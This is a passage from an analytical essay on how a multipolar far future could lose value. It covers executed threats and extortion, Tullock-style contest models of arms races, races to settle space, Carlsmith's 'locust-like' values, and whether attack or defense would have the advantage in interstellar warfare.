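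Baumann points out that much of this spending would come long before any threat. A potential victim might build up the ability to retaliate, which others could easily mistake for preparation to extort. She might also keep her wealth in a form that is useless to an extorter, such as knowledge, even if money would serve her better. Most agents would benefit if extortion became harder for everyone, but each would rather the others did the work, so they may do too little of it.

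Payments and wasted resources can at worst reduce the value of the future to zero, whereas executed threats can push it lower.

### How a small share of threats could cancel most of the value

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about executed threats is easiest to follow with the formula they leave implicit. Let x be the share of resources spent on executed threats, and suppose all other resources go to their best use. Let w be the harm done by a unit of resources spent on executed threats, divided by the good done by a unit put to its best use. The value of the future is then (1 − x) − wx.

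They consider threats that use 1 percent of resources in the worst possible way. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 0.98, only two percentage points less than it would be without the threats. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worth −0.01, and it would have been better for nothing to exist. They use the figure of 100 as an illustration and don't argue that it is correct.

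The argument therefore depends on w being well above 1, which can be defended in two ways. First, some people hold the moral view that preventing a terrible life matters more than creating a wonderful one, so suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Second, extreme suffering might take fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of happiness. If it took a hundredth as much, w would be 100 even for someone who gives equal weight to pleasure and pain, but nobody knows whether it does. If neither claim is true, executed threats would have to use up a large share of resources to do comparable damage.

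The calculation also assumes that everything else goes perfectly. If it doesn't, it takes less harm to make the future worthless. MacAskill's best guess is that a future in which humanity survives will achieve 5 to 10 percent of what it could. If the untouched 99 percent of resources achieved a tenth of their potential, they would contribute 0.099, and threats using the other 1 percent would cancel all of it with a w of only 10.

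Alice could instead threaten to withhold or destroy something Bob values. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about this, because a threatener can usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening to create something terrible. A future with many extorters would therefore tend to produce the threats that would do the most damage if carried out.

On views that limit how good things can get, the effect of harm depends on how the limit is applied. If a view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, a civilization with far more good than it needs to reach the limit can absorb some harm without losing value. If a view adds up goods and bads separately, more good can't make up for harm once the good has reached its maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, for each kind of view, whether a future in which different groups trade would achieve most of the attainable value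 if a small but meaningful share of resources went to executed threats.

| Moral view | Would the future achieve most of attainable value? |
|---|---|
| Limit on good, applied after subtracting bads, which don't weigh heavily | Likely |
| Limit on good, applied after subtracting bads, which weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Limit on good, with goods and bads added separately | Unlikely. At best zero overall if bads have a limit at least as large, and probably worse than nothing if they have no limit |
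| Linear values, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, mainly because groups with linear values have little to gain from trading with each other |
| Linear values, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

Bounded values protect much less against executed threats than against the destruction of resources in war. Someone who thinks a flourishing solar system is nearly as good as the future can get might hardly care if a war destroyed half the galaxies, but might care a great deal if someone used one galaxy for torture.

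MacAskill and Moorhouse, who have not studied threats in depth themselves, say there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish work that can make readers more likely to use threats. So outsiders have few ways to check how worried the researchers should be.

### Why executed threats might be rare, and why that may not be enough

A threat that is carried out, like a war, leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. An extorter gains nothing by threatening a target she knows will refuse, and a target who knows she will carry out her threat usually gives in. Carried-out threats should therefore be uncommon when both sides have good information. They would come mostly from one side misjudging how stubborn the other was, or from both sides making commitments before they knew about each other's. An extorter who worries about such mistakes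 has a reason to threaten no more than she needs to, because carrying out the threat may hurt her too.

Extortion is fairly rare today, which Baumann attributes largely to the threat of prosecution. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that existing legal systems don't rule out every threat that destroys value, which suggests that an objective line is hard to draw. For example, if Alice can legally mistreat animals, her threat to do so may break no law. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups with different values would necessarily agree on a legal system that ruled out all such threats, or that it would last. Extorters today are also vulnerable to retaliation from the people around them, whereas a future actor that nobody could punish would lose much less by carrying out its threats.

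Several extorters could also choose the same victim, who can't satisfy them all. Each might make a larger threat than the last, and some would probably carry theirs out. Baumann calls this a threat auction. He doubts that it would work well, since the victim would lose more by giving in than by refusing everyone. That would discourage extorters who anticipated it, but not those who had already committed to carrying out their threats.

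Even if executed threats were unlikely, they could dominate the expected value of the future. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that nobody carries out any threat and the future is perfect, with a value of 1, and a one-in-ten chance that executed threats consume a tenth of all resources. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods (w = 100), the future with executed threats is worth −9.1, and the expected value is slightly below zero. If they weigh the same (w = 1), the expected value is 0.98. Much of the disagreement about threats is therefore about w, and learning how often people carry them out would not settle it.

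The effective value of w may be lower than the worst case suggests, because extorters aim at what their particular victim cares about. If Bob's greatest fear is that someone will demolish his shrines, carrying out that threat is a disaster by his standards but close to neutral by most others. Only threats that are terrible on the correct moral view reduce the value of the future in the sense that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Threats of suffering are the obvious worry. Because so many views agree that suffering is bad, these threats are useful against many different victims, though more people also have a reason to punish whoever makes them.

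### Writers who put suffering first

Some writers think that preventing suffering should come before creating happiness, so for them w is very high or the good hardly counts. They class threats among s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. MacAskill is moderately optimistic about a future of trade and compromise, but he says this view sets s-risks aside, which he calls a big caveat. His optimism therefore leaves out most of what matters to people who put suffering first.

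If suffering decides the question, a single controller is better only if it would cause less suffering than a world of rivals. It would have nobody to extort, but it could be cruel, or indifferent to suffering that was useful to it. A high w counts just as heavily against a cruel ruler who spends 1 percent of all resources on torture as against extorters who do the same.

Most of the proposed remedies assume that many actors will remain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a company that wants to use robots capable of suffering and agrees with its opponents to use them only where they matter most. The terms depend on each side's chance of winning a conflict, so even a movement that expected to lose could reduce suffering by bargaining. This is close to Nash's reasoning, except that the terms depend on the chance of victory instead of the threat.

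Baumann wants to make threats less attractive to everyone who might make them. He sees some promise in ensuring that all future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough to fear retaliation. That condition could hold among rivals of similar strength, but it would fail if one of them came close to complete control while the others still had something worth extorting.

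## What arms races and races to settle space use up

Rivals can use up resources without fighting or carrying out any threat, as Alice and Bob did when they spent theirs on a button and a shield. Economists study this waste as a contest, in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and nobody gets back what they spent.

### The contest model

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If A spends 30 and B spends 10, A has a 75 percent chance of winning. The model also applies if the rivals divide the prize, as they might divide territory, in which case A gets 75 percent of it.

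If neither spent anything, each would have an even chance and could expect 50. But either could then win for certain by spending 1, so both spend more, until each is spending 25. A then expects 50 from the prize, which leaves 25 after its spending. Raising its spending to 30 would leave it with 24.5, and cutting it to 20 would leave it with 24.4. B is in the same position, so neither has a reason to change. Together they have spent half the prize's value, and their odds are the same as if both had spent nothing.

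The same reasoning works for any number of rivals. A rival that spends x while the others spend Y in total expects to gain 100x/(x + Y) − x. This gain is highest when the last unit spent adds one unit to the rival's expected winnings, or 100Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If n identical rivals all choose this way, each spends 100(n − 1)/n². Ten rivals therefore spend 9 each, for a total of 90, or nine tenths of the prize. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, so its average gain is 10 − 9 = 1.

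The economist Gordon Tullock's version of the model adds a number, r, for how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. Each rival's chance is its spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of everyone's spending raised to the same power. If r is 0, spending makes no difference. If r is 1, the model is the one above. If r is 2, a side that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when r is 1. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives what each rival spends when r is no more than 1. In that case, n identical rivals together spend r(n − 1)/n of the prize.

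| Number of rivals | Share of the prize spent if r = 0.5 | Share spent if r = 1 | Value of r at which they spend the whole prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 1.11 |

The formula holds until r reaches the value in the last column, n/(n − 1), as *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) explains. Above that value, rivals who followed it would lose money. If r were 3, two rivals would each spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, so each would do better to drop out. But if one dropped out, the other could win by spending almost nothing, so dropping out would have been a mistake. For such cases, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, found an equilibrium in which the rivals choose their spending at random and, on average, use up the whole prize.

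Corchón reports that the political economist Stergios Skaperdas proved in 1996 that Tullock's version follows from a short list of conditions. Anyone who spends something must have some chance of winning. Spending more must raise the spender's chances and lower everyone else's. It can't matter who the rivals are, or whether they count their spending in dollars or cents. And the odds between any two rivals can't depend on who else takes part. Corchón finds this last condition debatable. In a league of three teams, for example, the first may always do better than the second when they play each other but still lose the league because of its results against the third. The same could happen in a multipolar future if a third power's behavior changed the odds between two others.

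Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, proposed a version in which the odds depend on the difference between the rivals' spending rather than the ratio. A side that spends nothing while its rival spends a little is at a slight disadvantage, whereas in Tullock's version it is certain to lose. Suppose the first unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning a prize of 100 by a quarter of a percentage point. That unit costs 1 but adds only 0.25 to the side's expected winnings, so neither side arms. Whether there is an arms race can therefore depend on how much a small lead in spending improves the odds, which is one reason to ask whether attack or defense would have the advantage in space.

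### Why real rivals usually spend less

Lobbyists often spend very little to win very valuable favors, though the model seems to predict that they would spend much more. Economists call this the Tullock paradox. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) lists several explanations proposed by others, including risk aversion and uncertainty about the number of rivals. Spending may also be low because the rivals value the prize differently. If r is 1 and the prize is worth 100 to A but only 10 to B, A spends about 8.3 and B about 0.8, for a total of about 9. If both valued it at 100, they would spend 50 in total.

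*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending in a contest of many battles is also always less than the prize's full value, partly because a side that has fallen behind has less reason to keep trying. But the upper limit it proves gets closer to the full value as the contest gets longer, so the result gives little assurance that a very long rivalry would use up much less than the prize is worth.

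Dickson and colleagues suggest that rivals waste a smaller fraction of a larger prize because each additional part of it may be worth less than the last. Suppose two rivals divide a prize, and each values its share at the square root of its size. Under the paper's formula, they spend 2.5 percent of a prize of 200, but only 0.25 percent of a prize of 20,000.

In a contest over galaxies, actors with bounded values might put few resources into getting more of them, but for actors with linear values, a larger prize does not reduce the waste. Dickson and colleagues, however, treat the burden of effort separately from the prize. If the rivals made weapons from spare galaxies that meant little to them, they would be more willing to use those galaxies up.

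In laboratory contests, however, people often spend more than the model predicts, as *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* notes. Dickson and colleagues suggest that this may be because the prizes are small. There is also a theoretical reason to expect overspending. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that behavior that survives evolution differs from what self-interested rivals would choose, and can use up more than the prize is worth.

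Evolution has this effect because it rewards doing better than others. In the example with a prize of 100, A and B each spend 25 and are left with 25. If A raises its spending to 30, A is left with 24.5 and B with 20.5. A loses half a unit but gets ahead by 4. If each side cared only about its lead, each would spend 50, using up the whole prize. So the waste could be much greater if groups that outgrow their rivals replace them.

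### What the world spends on arms

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, the most the institute has ever recorded. That was 2.5 percent of world economic output, up from 2.4 percent in 2024. The share was the highest since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026).

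Much of this spending looks like the waste in the model. Algeria and Morocco, for example, have a long-standing dispute, especially over Western Sahara, and SIPRI says tension between them largely drives their military spending. In 2025 that spending rose by 11 percent in Algeria and 6.6 percent in Morocco. Algeria's came to 8.8 percent of its output and a quarter of all government spending.

Still, 2.5 percent is much less than a half or nine tenths. If the future lost the same share of its resources to arms forever, and lost nothing else to conflict, it would be worth about 2.5 percent less on linear values. Preventing that loss would gain far too little to make up for a large loss of value breadth.

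The figure isn't a fair test of the model, however, because states today aren't competing for all of the world's output. If they were competing over a twentieth of it, spending 2.5 percent of world output would use up half of the prize, which is what the model predicts for two equal rivals when r is 1. The figure also leaves out the destruction that wars cause, and it includes spending unrelated to racing a rival state, such as Nigeria's campaign against insurgents.

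Countries at war spend far more than the world average. Russia spent 7.5 percent of its output on its military in 2025. Ukraine spent 40 percent, up from 3.7 percent in 2016. The low average therefore depends on most states not having to fight for survival.

### The race to settle the universe

Space could give rivals much more to compete for, because nobody owns it yet. The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models what might happen if space goes to whoever arrives first. In the model, probes travel between star systems, and each one that arrives founds a colony that grows and then launches more probes. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed system, which seems especially hard when probes travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The colonies act independently and have varied goals.

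Hanson's main result is that, at the front of the expansion, an average of only one probe from each colony survives to found another. If two survived, the colony could have launched fewer probes earlier and still had one survivor, which would have arrived sooner. Its descendants would then pull ahead of everyone else's. After many generations, the settlers at the front are those who gave up every spare probe to arrive sooner, and all of their colonies' growth, however fast, goes into keeping up.

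Most of the settled universe lies behind the front. If the settlers there keep their ancestors' goals, they try to catch up with it instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks mostly untouched. The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. Someone could still use what the front leaves behind, and Hanson considers slower waves of settlers with different goals. He doesn't estimate how much value the race would destroy, because he was mainly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

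Wei Dai, an early reader of Hanson's paper, suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that this would last long, but said that someone would have to model it to be sure. He had noted in the original paper that it left out property rights and coordination among colonies, among other things. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants behave on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

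In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the resources that space probes could reach. He calculates that the matter in one solar system could power thousands of tons of probes toward every star within reach, at about 96 percent of the speed of light. Going faster soon stops being worthwhile, because nothing can exceed the speed of light and collisions with dust and gas become more dangerous.

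The two models differ mainly in how far each journey goes. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are only a few generations. If direct flights are possible, the race may be over before selection has produced settlers like Hanson's.

Sandberg still thinks the race could do harm. Groups that have reached the speed limit may launch huge numbers of probes in the hope that one arrives first. More seriously, he argues that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the very distant future, when a colder universe would let computers do much more with the same energy. Using them too early could make them 10³⁰ times less valuable. On linear values, settlers who used their resources early for fear of losing them would waste practically everything. Sandberg adds that groups can't enforce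 rules on each other once they are too far apart to influence each other, so they would need good rules before then.

### Competitors who want the race

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse.

The first is a race that everyone in it would prefer to stop. Suppose two groups are racing for 100 galaxies, and a group can arrive first only by burning 40 percent of each galaxy it reaches. If neither burns anything, each gets 50 galaxies intact. If only one burns resources, it gets all 100 galaxies, with 60 galaxies' worth of resources left. If both burn resources, they arrive together and each is left with 30 galaxies' worth. Each group does better by burning, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. Arms races have the same structure. Carlsmith proposes coordination, because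 an enforceable agreement to stop would benefit everyone. He is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible.

The other problem is that some values may have a built-in advantage. Carlsmith discusses this using the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power, and so need not fall behind. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with paperclips can build the same probes, send them at the same speed and defend the same territory. They need to differ only at the end, when one makes people and the other makes paperclips.

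Carlsmith's main example of how the assumption could fail is "locust-like" values, which favor growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust has no other use for a galaxy, so it might burn 99 percent of one to reach the next slightly sooner. If a locust competes for 100 galaxies with a group that wants to use them, the group loses all 100 by refusing to do the same. If the group copies the locust, it wins 50 galaxies but burns nearly everything it wanted them for, leaving 1 percent of their resources, or half a galaxy's worth.

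An agreement to stop burning would get a paperclip maker more paperclips, but it wouldn't help with the locust, which wants to burn and would get nothing in return for stopping. The same is true of an arms race with a rival that likes building weapons for their own sake.

Carlsmith may be slightly too pessimistic about bargaining with locusts. If a race would end in a 50–50 split, a locust that cares only about how much it consumes would prefer a deal that gave it 60 galaxies and left the other 40 alone. The other group would have 40 intact galaxies instead of half of one. But the locust would consume most of the universe, and someone would have to stop it from using its new strength to take the rest.

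The assumption can also fail without locusts. Good people may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering. They may have to protect fragile biological humans, or spend resources on keeping their values from changing. They may also lose time by thinking carefully while others rush ahead.

Carlsmith admits that real competition might never produce anything like a locust, and that it is a little unfair to pick the most troublesome of all possible values. He still worries because competition rewards anyone who starts to value power and growth for their own sake, so it may push values in that direction even if nobody sets out to create a locust. He also thinks a world of locusts might not be worthless. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outcompete each other, and intelligent beings that can reflect on themselves may be conscious. He suggests that such a future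 might resemble nature today, about which people have mixed feelings.

A commenter on the transcript thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defense would have the advantage in space, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. This is a personal guess, but it is one of the few figures offered for this kind of loss.

Since agreement can't remove locusts, Carlsmith's remedy is to stop them from arising or becoming powerful. This could mean banning the creation of agents with such values, or enforcing limits on settling space, population growth, new technology or military power. He finds this frightening because the people who enforced the limits could become tyrants or stifle learning and experiment. He compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also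 isn't sure such control is possible, since competition can restart inside whatever system enforces the limits. A civilization that limited competition might also lose to any aliens who hadn't, although Carlsmith guesses that nobody else is close enough to matter.

He still concludes that the best futures would require a lot of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. He thinks unlimited competition would plausibly be terrible, and that people shouldn't simply let it run.

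This supports having an authority that can stop locusts, but not necessarily a single controller. One member of Carlsmith's audience proposed allowing all values except those of locusts. Carlsmith replied that this would help if only a narrow range of values turned out to have a dangerous advantage. The authority could then leave everyone else free to pursue their own aims. If more kinds of values had that advantage, the authority would have to forbid more of them and would come closer to deciding what everyone may want.

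## Whether attack or defense would have the advantage in space

How much rivals must spend on weapons, and how often they use them, depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Political scientists call this the offense-defense balance. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis wrote that offense has the advantage when destroying an opponent's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. One measure of the balance is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack.

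Suppose a galaxy holds 100 units of resources that a rival wants, and the rival must use 20 units to overcome each unit of defense. With five units of defense, an attack would use as much as the rival could gain, so the owner can deter it with 5 percent of the galaxy's resources. If overcoming each unit of defense took only one unit, the owner would need the whole galaxy's resources for defense. If it took less than one, the owner would have to threaten retaliation or strike first.

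The argument for a single controller is strongest if attacking takes few resources. If defending takes few resources, a divided universe could stay peaceful without losing much value, except where a rival hates its neighbor or likes war for its own sake. Such a rival might use more resources to take a galaxy than the galaxy is worth.

Jervis also asked whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can't, a state that arms only to protect itself still alarms its neighbors. He thought the danger was greatest when offense had the advantage and states couldn't tell the weapons apart.

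### Satellites today

Military writers often argue that Earth orbit favors attack. On land, a defender can hide its forces, build fortifications and fight close to its supplies, while an invader tires as it advances. A satellite has few of these advantages because it follows a predictable path in plain view, far from any base.

Such beliefs matter even if they are mistaken. The US officer Townsend explained in *Space* (2018) that perceptions of the balance between attack and defense determine military doctrine, doctrine drives what the military buys, and those purchases reinforce the perceptions.

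*Embracing orbital warfare*, from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, defines orbital warfare as the use of assets in space to control space, through military effects, movement and maneuver in orbit. It says this warfare has already begun, in the form of spying, threats and contests for position that stop short of open war. At *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a panel held by the Washington think tank CSIS, a speaker said that nearly every country the panel tracks has some electronic warfare capability, while fewer have weapons more likely to escalate a conflict.

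However, Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit decisively toward defense, because shooting down one satellite does little harm if thousands remain.

### Lasers between galaxies

The most detailed case for defense concerns a much larger war. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Millidge imagines an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy belongs to one civilization that can use all of the galaxy's energy and has reached the limits of technology. He assumes the two are about equally strong and that nothing travels faster than light, and he leaves out diplomacy, alliances and cyberattacks. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy than a prepared defender, but warns that he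 isn't a physicist.

The attacker's first weapon is a laser powered by Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around stars. Beams from many stars could converge on one target with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts. The target would have no warning before the beams arrived.

Millidge is wrong that transmitters thousands of kilometers wide could focus this weapon on a spot a few hundred kilometers wide. Light spreads as it travels, and the spot's width is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the transmitter's width. At a wavelength of 1 micrometer, a spot 300 kilometers wide requires a transmitter nearly 100 million kilometers wide, more than half the distance from Earth to the Sun. A transmitter 3,000 kilometers wide would produce a spot about 8 million kilometers wide.

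Millidge also says the laser would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds. Rob Wiblin, of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a similar figure in a 2026 video about the essay. But blowing Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which a beam of 10³⁵ watts would deliver in about two milliseconds.

Correcting these figures wouldn't save Earth. Even if the spot were 8 million kilometers wide, Earth would catch enough of the beam to break up in about 15 minutes. The larger transmitter is also feasible, since a Dyson sphere as wide as Earth's orbit would have more than enough room for it.

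An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies the mistake about the transmitter but makes another in correcting it. It gives the required width as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters. By its own formula, though, a transmitter that wide would focus the beam to a spot less than a kilometer across. The critique also objects that transmitters spread across a galaxy couldn't synchronize during a battle, because no signal travels faster than light. But each star's transmitter could form its own beam, and the attackers could agree on the timing long in advance.

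The defender is protected mainly because the attacker can't see where anything is now. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it must predict where a target will be 5 million years after the moment it sees.

Predicting a target's position is easy for stars and planets but hard for a habitat that moves unpredictably. Millidge doesn't calculate how much movement a habitat would need to escape the beam. If it changed its speed by 100 meters per second, it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of its predicted position when the beam arrived. A 10³⁵-watt beam spread over a circle that large would be about a tenth as intense as sunlight on Earth. A change of only 1 meter per second wouldn't be enough, because the beam could cover the smaller circle at nearly a thousand times the intensity of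 sunlight on Earth.

So Millidge's defender abandons fixed positions and treats anything that can't move as expendable. It extracts the hydrogen from its stars and distributes it as fuel among billions of habitats, which keep changing their orbits. The critique objects that these habitats would give off as much waste heat as a compact civilization. An attacker could therefore see them, but its images would be old and wouldn't show where to aim.

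Millidge's other idea, hiding behind a black hole, is weaker. According to the critique, a black hole's gravity bends passing light toward a focus on the far side.

### Projectiles and invasion fleets

The attacker could launch objects at close to the speed of light to hit moving targets. The objects would need no explosives and could carry sensors and small engines, so they could choose their targets as they approached. Millidge imagines trillions of them, some of which split into smaller pieces before impact.

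Because these projectiles travel slower than light, a defender can see them coming. Higher speeds leave less warning but take more energy.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Warning if the defender sees the launch | Warning if the defender first sees it 1,000 light-years away | Energy needed, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280,000 years | 110 years | 1 |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 10 years | 4.7 |
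| 99.9% | 2,500 years | 1 year | 17 |

Attackers would try to keep their projectiles cold and dark. Defenders could search with enormous telescopes, place sensors far outside their galaxy and scatter dust in the likely paths of attack. The dust would damage the projectiles and make them glow. Millidge expects the defender to win but doesn't think this is guaranteed.

A defender who has found a projectile usually only needs to push it off course, because space is so empty. A laser can do this by burning material off one side. The critique disputes that this takes little energy, calculating that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometers off course, starting when it is one light-hour away, would take about 10²⁰ joules.

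But launching that projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. The critique also gives the defender 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover the distance. Light from the launch takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, so a defender with no sensors farther out would have only 400 seconds to respond. It would have to push ten times as hard, but would still use only about a hundred-thousandth as much energy as the attacker.

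The full comparison would be less lopsided, because it would have to include decoys, missed shots and the defender's sensors. Projectiles can also dodge, and an attacker could time waves of them to arrive as its lasers strike the defender's lasers.

Invasion ships do worse because they have to slow down. They must either carry fuel for braking, which means they take much more energy to launch, or use magnetic sails that drag against the thin gas between galaxies. Millidge expects either method to make them visible for thousands of years. The ships would then face a civilization with its industry already in place. He thinks an invasion could succeed only late in a war, if small self-replicating machines slipped through damaged defenses and built weapons inside the galaxy.

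Millidge's conclusion therefore still holds after the corrections for the war he describes. Such a war would last for millions of years, and the attacker would probably lose more than it could gain. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more by staying in its own galaxy.

Even if nobody ever attacked, however, the threat of attack would cause losses. Habitats scattered across a galaxy take longer to communicate, and Millidge says that giving up dense centers would limit how fast and how deeply a civilization could think. A civilization might have to disperse in advance, because a laser attack would come without warning. Millidge doesn't estimate the size of this loss.

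### Closer and weaker targets

Much of the defender's advantage comes from the distance between galaxies. Millidge thinks attack and defense would be much more evenly matched between neighboring solar systems or between factions in the same galaxy, though defense would keep a small advantage.

For example, suppose the rivals are 10 light-years apart. The attacker has to predict only 20 years of movement. In that time, a habitat that changes its speed by 100 meters per second would drift less than half the distance from Earth to the Sun. A laser with the power of a single star could cover that whole area at more than 20 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth. It could cover only one such area at a time, but the habitats would have to move much faster to be safe. This matters for the argument about a single controller because rivals who came from Earth would start out close together.

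The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considers this kind of war in *Colder Wars* and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. He lists four features of nuclear weapons that made striking first attractive early in the Cold War:

- An attacker can strike everywhere at once.
- Each strike is devastating.
- The victim can't block the strikes.
- The victim can't see them early enough to respond.

Branwen argues that all four would be even more pronounced in space, where an attacker could steer comets, asteroids or small moons into an inhabited planet. Using moons is probably unrealistic, because accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take about 25,000 years of the Sun's entire output. Accelerating Halley's Comet to that speed would take about two hours of the Sun's output, which a civilization with a Dyson sphere could supply.

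Shattering such an object might not help, he says, because the fragments would keep coming. Millidge's defender would push it aside instead, but Branwen expects attackers to resist this. An asteroid can carry its own lasers, which need only delay the defenders until impact. He admits that it isn't clear which side would win, and he assumes the worse outcome.

He also doubts that retaliation could keep the peace. A fleet hidden in deep space could avenge a destroyed planet if it knew whom to attack. After a nuclear explosion, investigators can trace the material to the country that made it. But an attacker in space could use a comet from the victim's own solar system, or steal one from a third party to shift the blame. A laser is easier to trace, because the beam points back toward its source.

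Branwen and Millidge disagree partly because they imagine attacks on different kinds of civilization. Branwen considers one that lives on a planet, whose position anyone can predict centuries ahead, while Millidge considers one that has left planets. Millidge agrees that a civilization on planets would be easy to destroy.

Some civilizations may be unwilling to give up fixed structures. One objection in the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk on competition was that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge attacks quickly enough. Their owners would have to use less efficient designs or risk losing them, so defense would take a lot of resources.

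Millidge assumes that the two galaxies have similar resources, but one civilization could be far older than the other and have far more. If each unit of defense offsets 20 units of attack, a rival with 30 times the defender's resources could still win. The rival might not attack if conquest took more resources than the galaxy was worth, but the defender's safety would then depend on the rival's goals instead of the defender's own strength.

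### An estimate, and what it leaves out

In a comment, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave defense an 80 percent chance of having the advantage. The argument for defense in the discussion was that things in space are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever gets to resources first can use a small fraction of them to protect the rest. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defense would win, and that their confidence surprises him.

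He therefore infers that locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent, which assumes that everything is lost if attack has the advantage and nothing is lost if defense does. Greenblatt adds that people would need serious safeguards where defense isn't strong enough, or where nobody is sure yet that it is.

His estimate also leaves out weapons that destroy resources without capturing them. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a large enough disturbance might tip a small region into a more stable state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Moving habitats would not protect them. Only regions so distant that the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach would escape.

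Greenblatt thinks vacuum decay might let someone with few resources destroy everything unless there is policing everywhere, and that it could do as much damage as locust-like values. He put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at about 40 percent, based on what better-informed people had told him. If that guess is independent of the one about defense, there is only a 48 percent chance that defense has the advantage and vacuum decay is impossible.

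Triggering it would gain nobody any resources, so most rivals would have no reason to do it. But somebody who wanted to destroy the universe might, and an extorter could threaten to. Rivals in a divided future would therefore have a reason to keep police everywhere, though, as with locusts, the police need not answer to a single controller.

### Whether settling space breeds war

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would be dangerous because settlements elsewhere in the solar system would become independent, grow apart from Earth and have reason to fear it. Technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them toward it. He recommends giving up the goal of settling space for the foreseeable future.

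The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that settlers around different stars would evolve into different species with different minds, beliefs and political systems. They would have powerful weapons and little basis for trust. A central government couldn't keep order among them because its messages and police would take too long to arrive, and Torres expects deterrence to fail as well.

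Torres and Millidge draw opposite conclusions from the distances between settlements in space. Distance makes policing slow, as Torres says, but it also means that rivals would need more resources to conquer each other and would gain less by doing so. Which effect matters more depends on why the settlers would fight. Strong defenses should discourage settlers who want territory. If settlers would fight out of fear, defenses help only to the extent that each side trusts its own.

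Jervis's question of whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones matters here. Millidge notes that the lasers a civilization would use to attack another galaxy are much the same as those it would use to send power around its own, and that lasers also defend against projectiles. Neighbors might therefore be unable to tell whether a rival was preparing for war. A strong defense would make that uncertainty less dangerous, because a side that can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one.

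Torres's argument also counts against a single controller. If messages take too long for any government to keep order among the stars, a single controller would have the same difficulty.

### Rivals around a single star

Even if mature civilizations can defend themselves, humanity is not yet mature. Wiblin points out that it lives on a single planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. Human rivals are a more immediate concern than aliens. Wiblin thinks people could spread backup settlements around the solar system in the next thousand years, and that aliens are very unlikely to attack in that time, since none have in the last billion.

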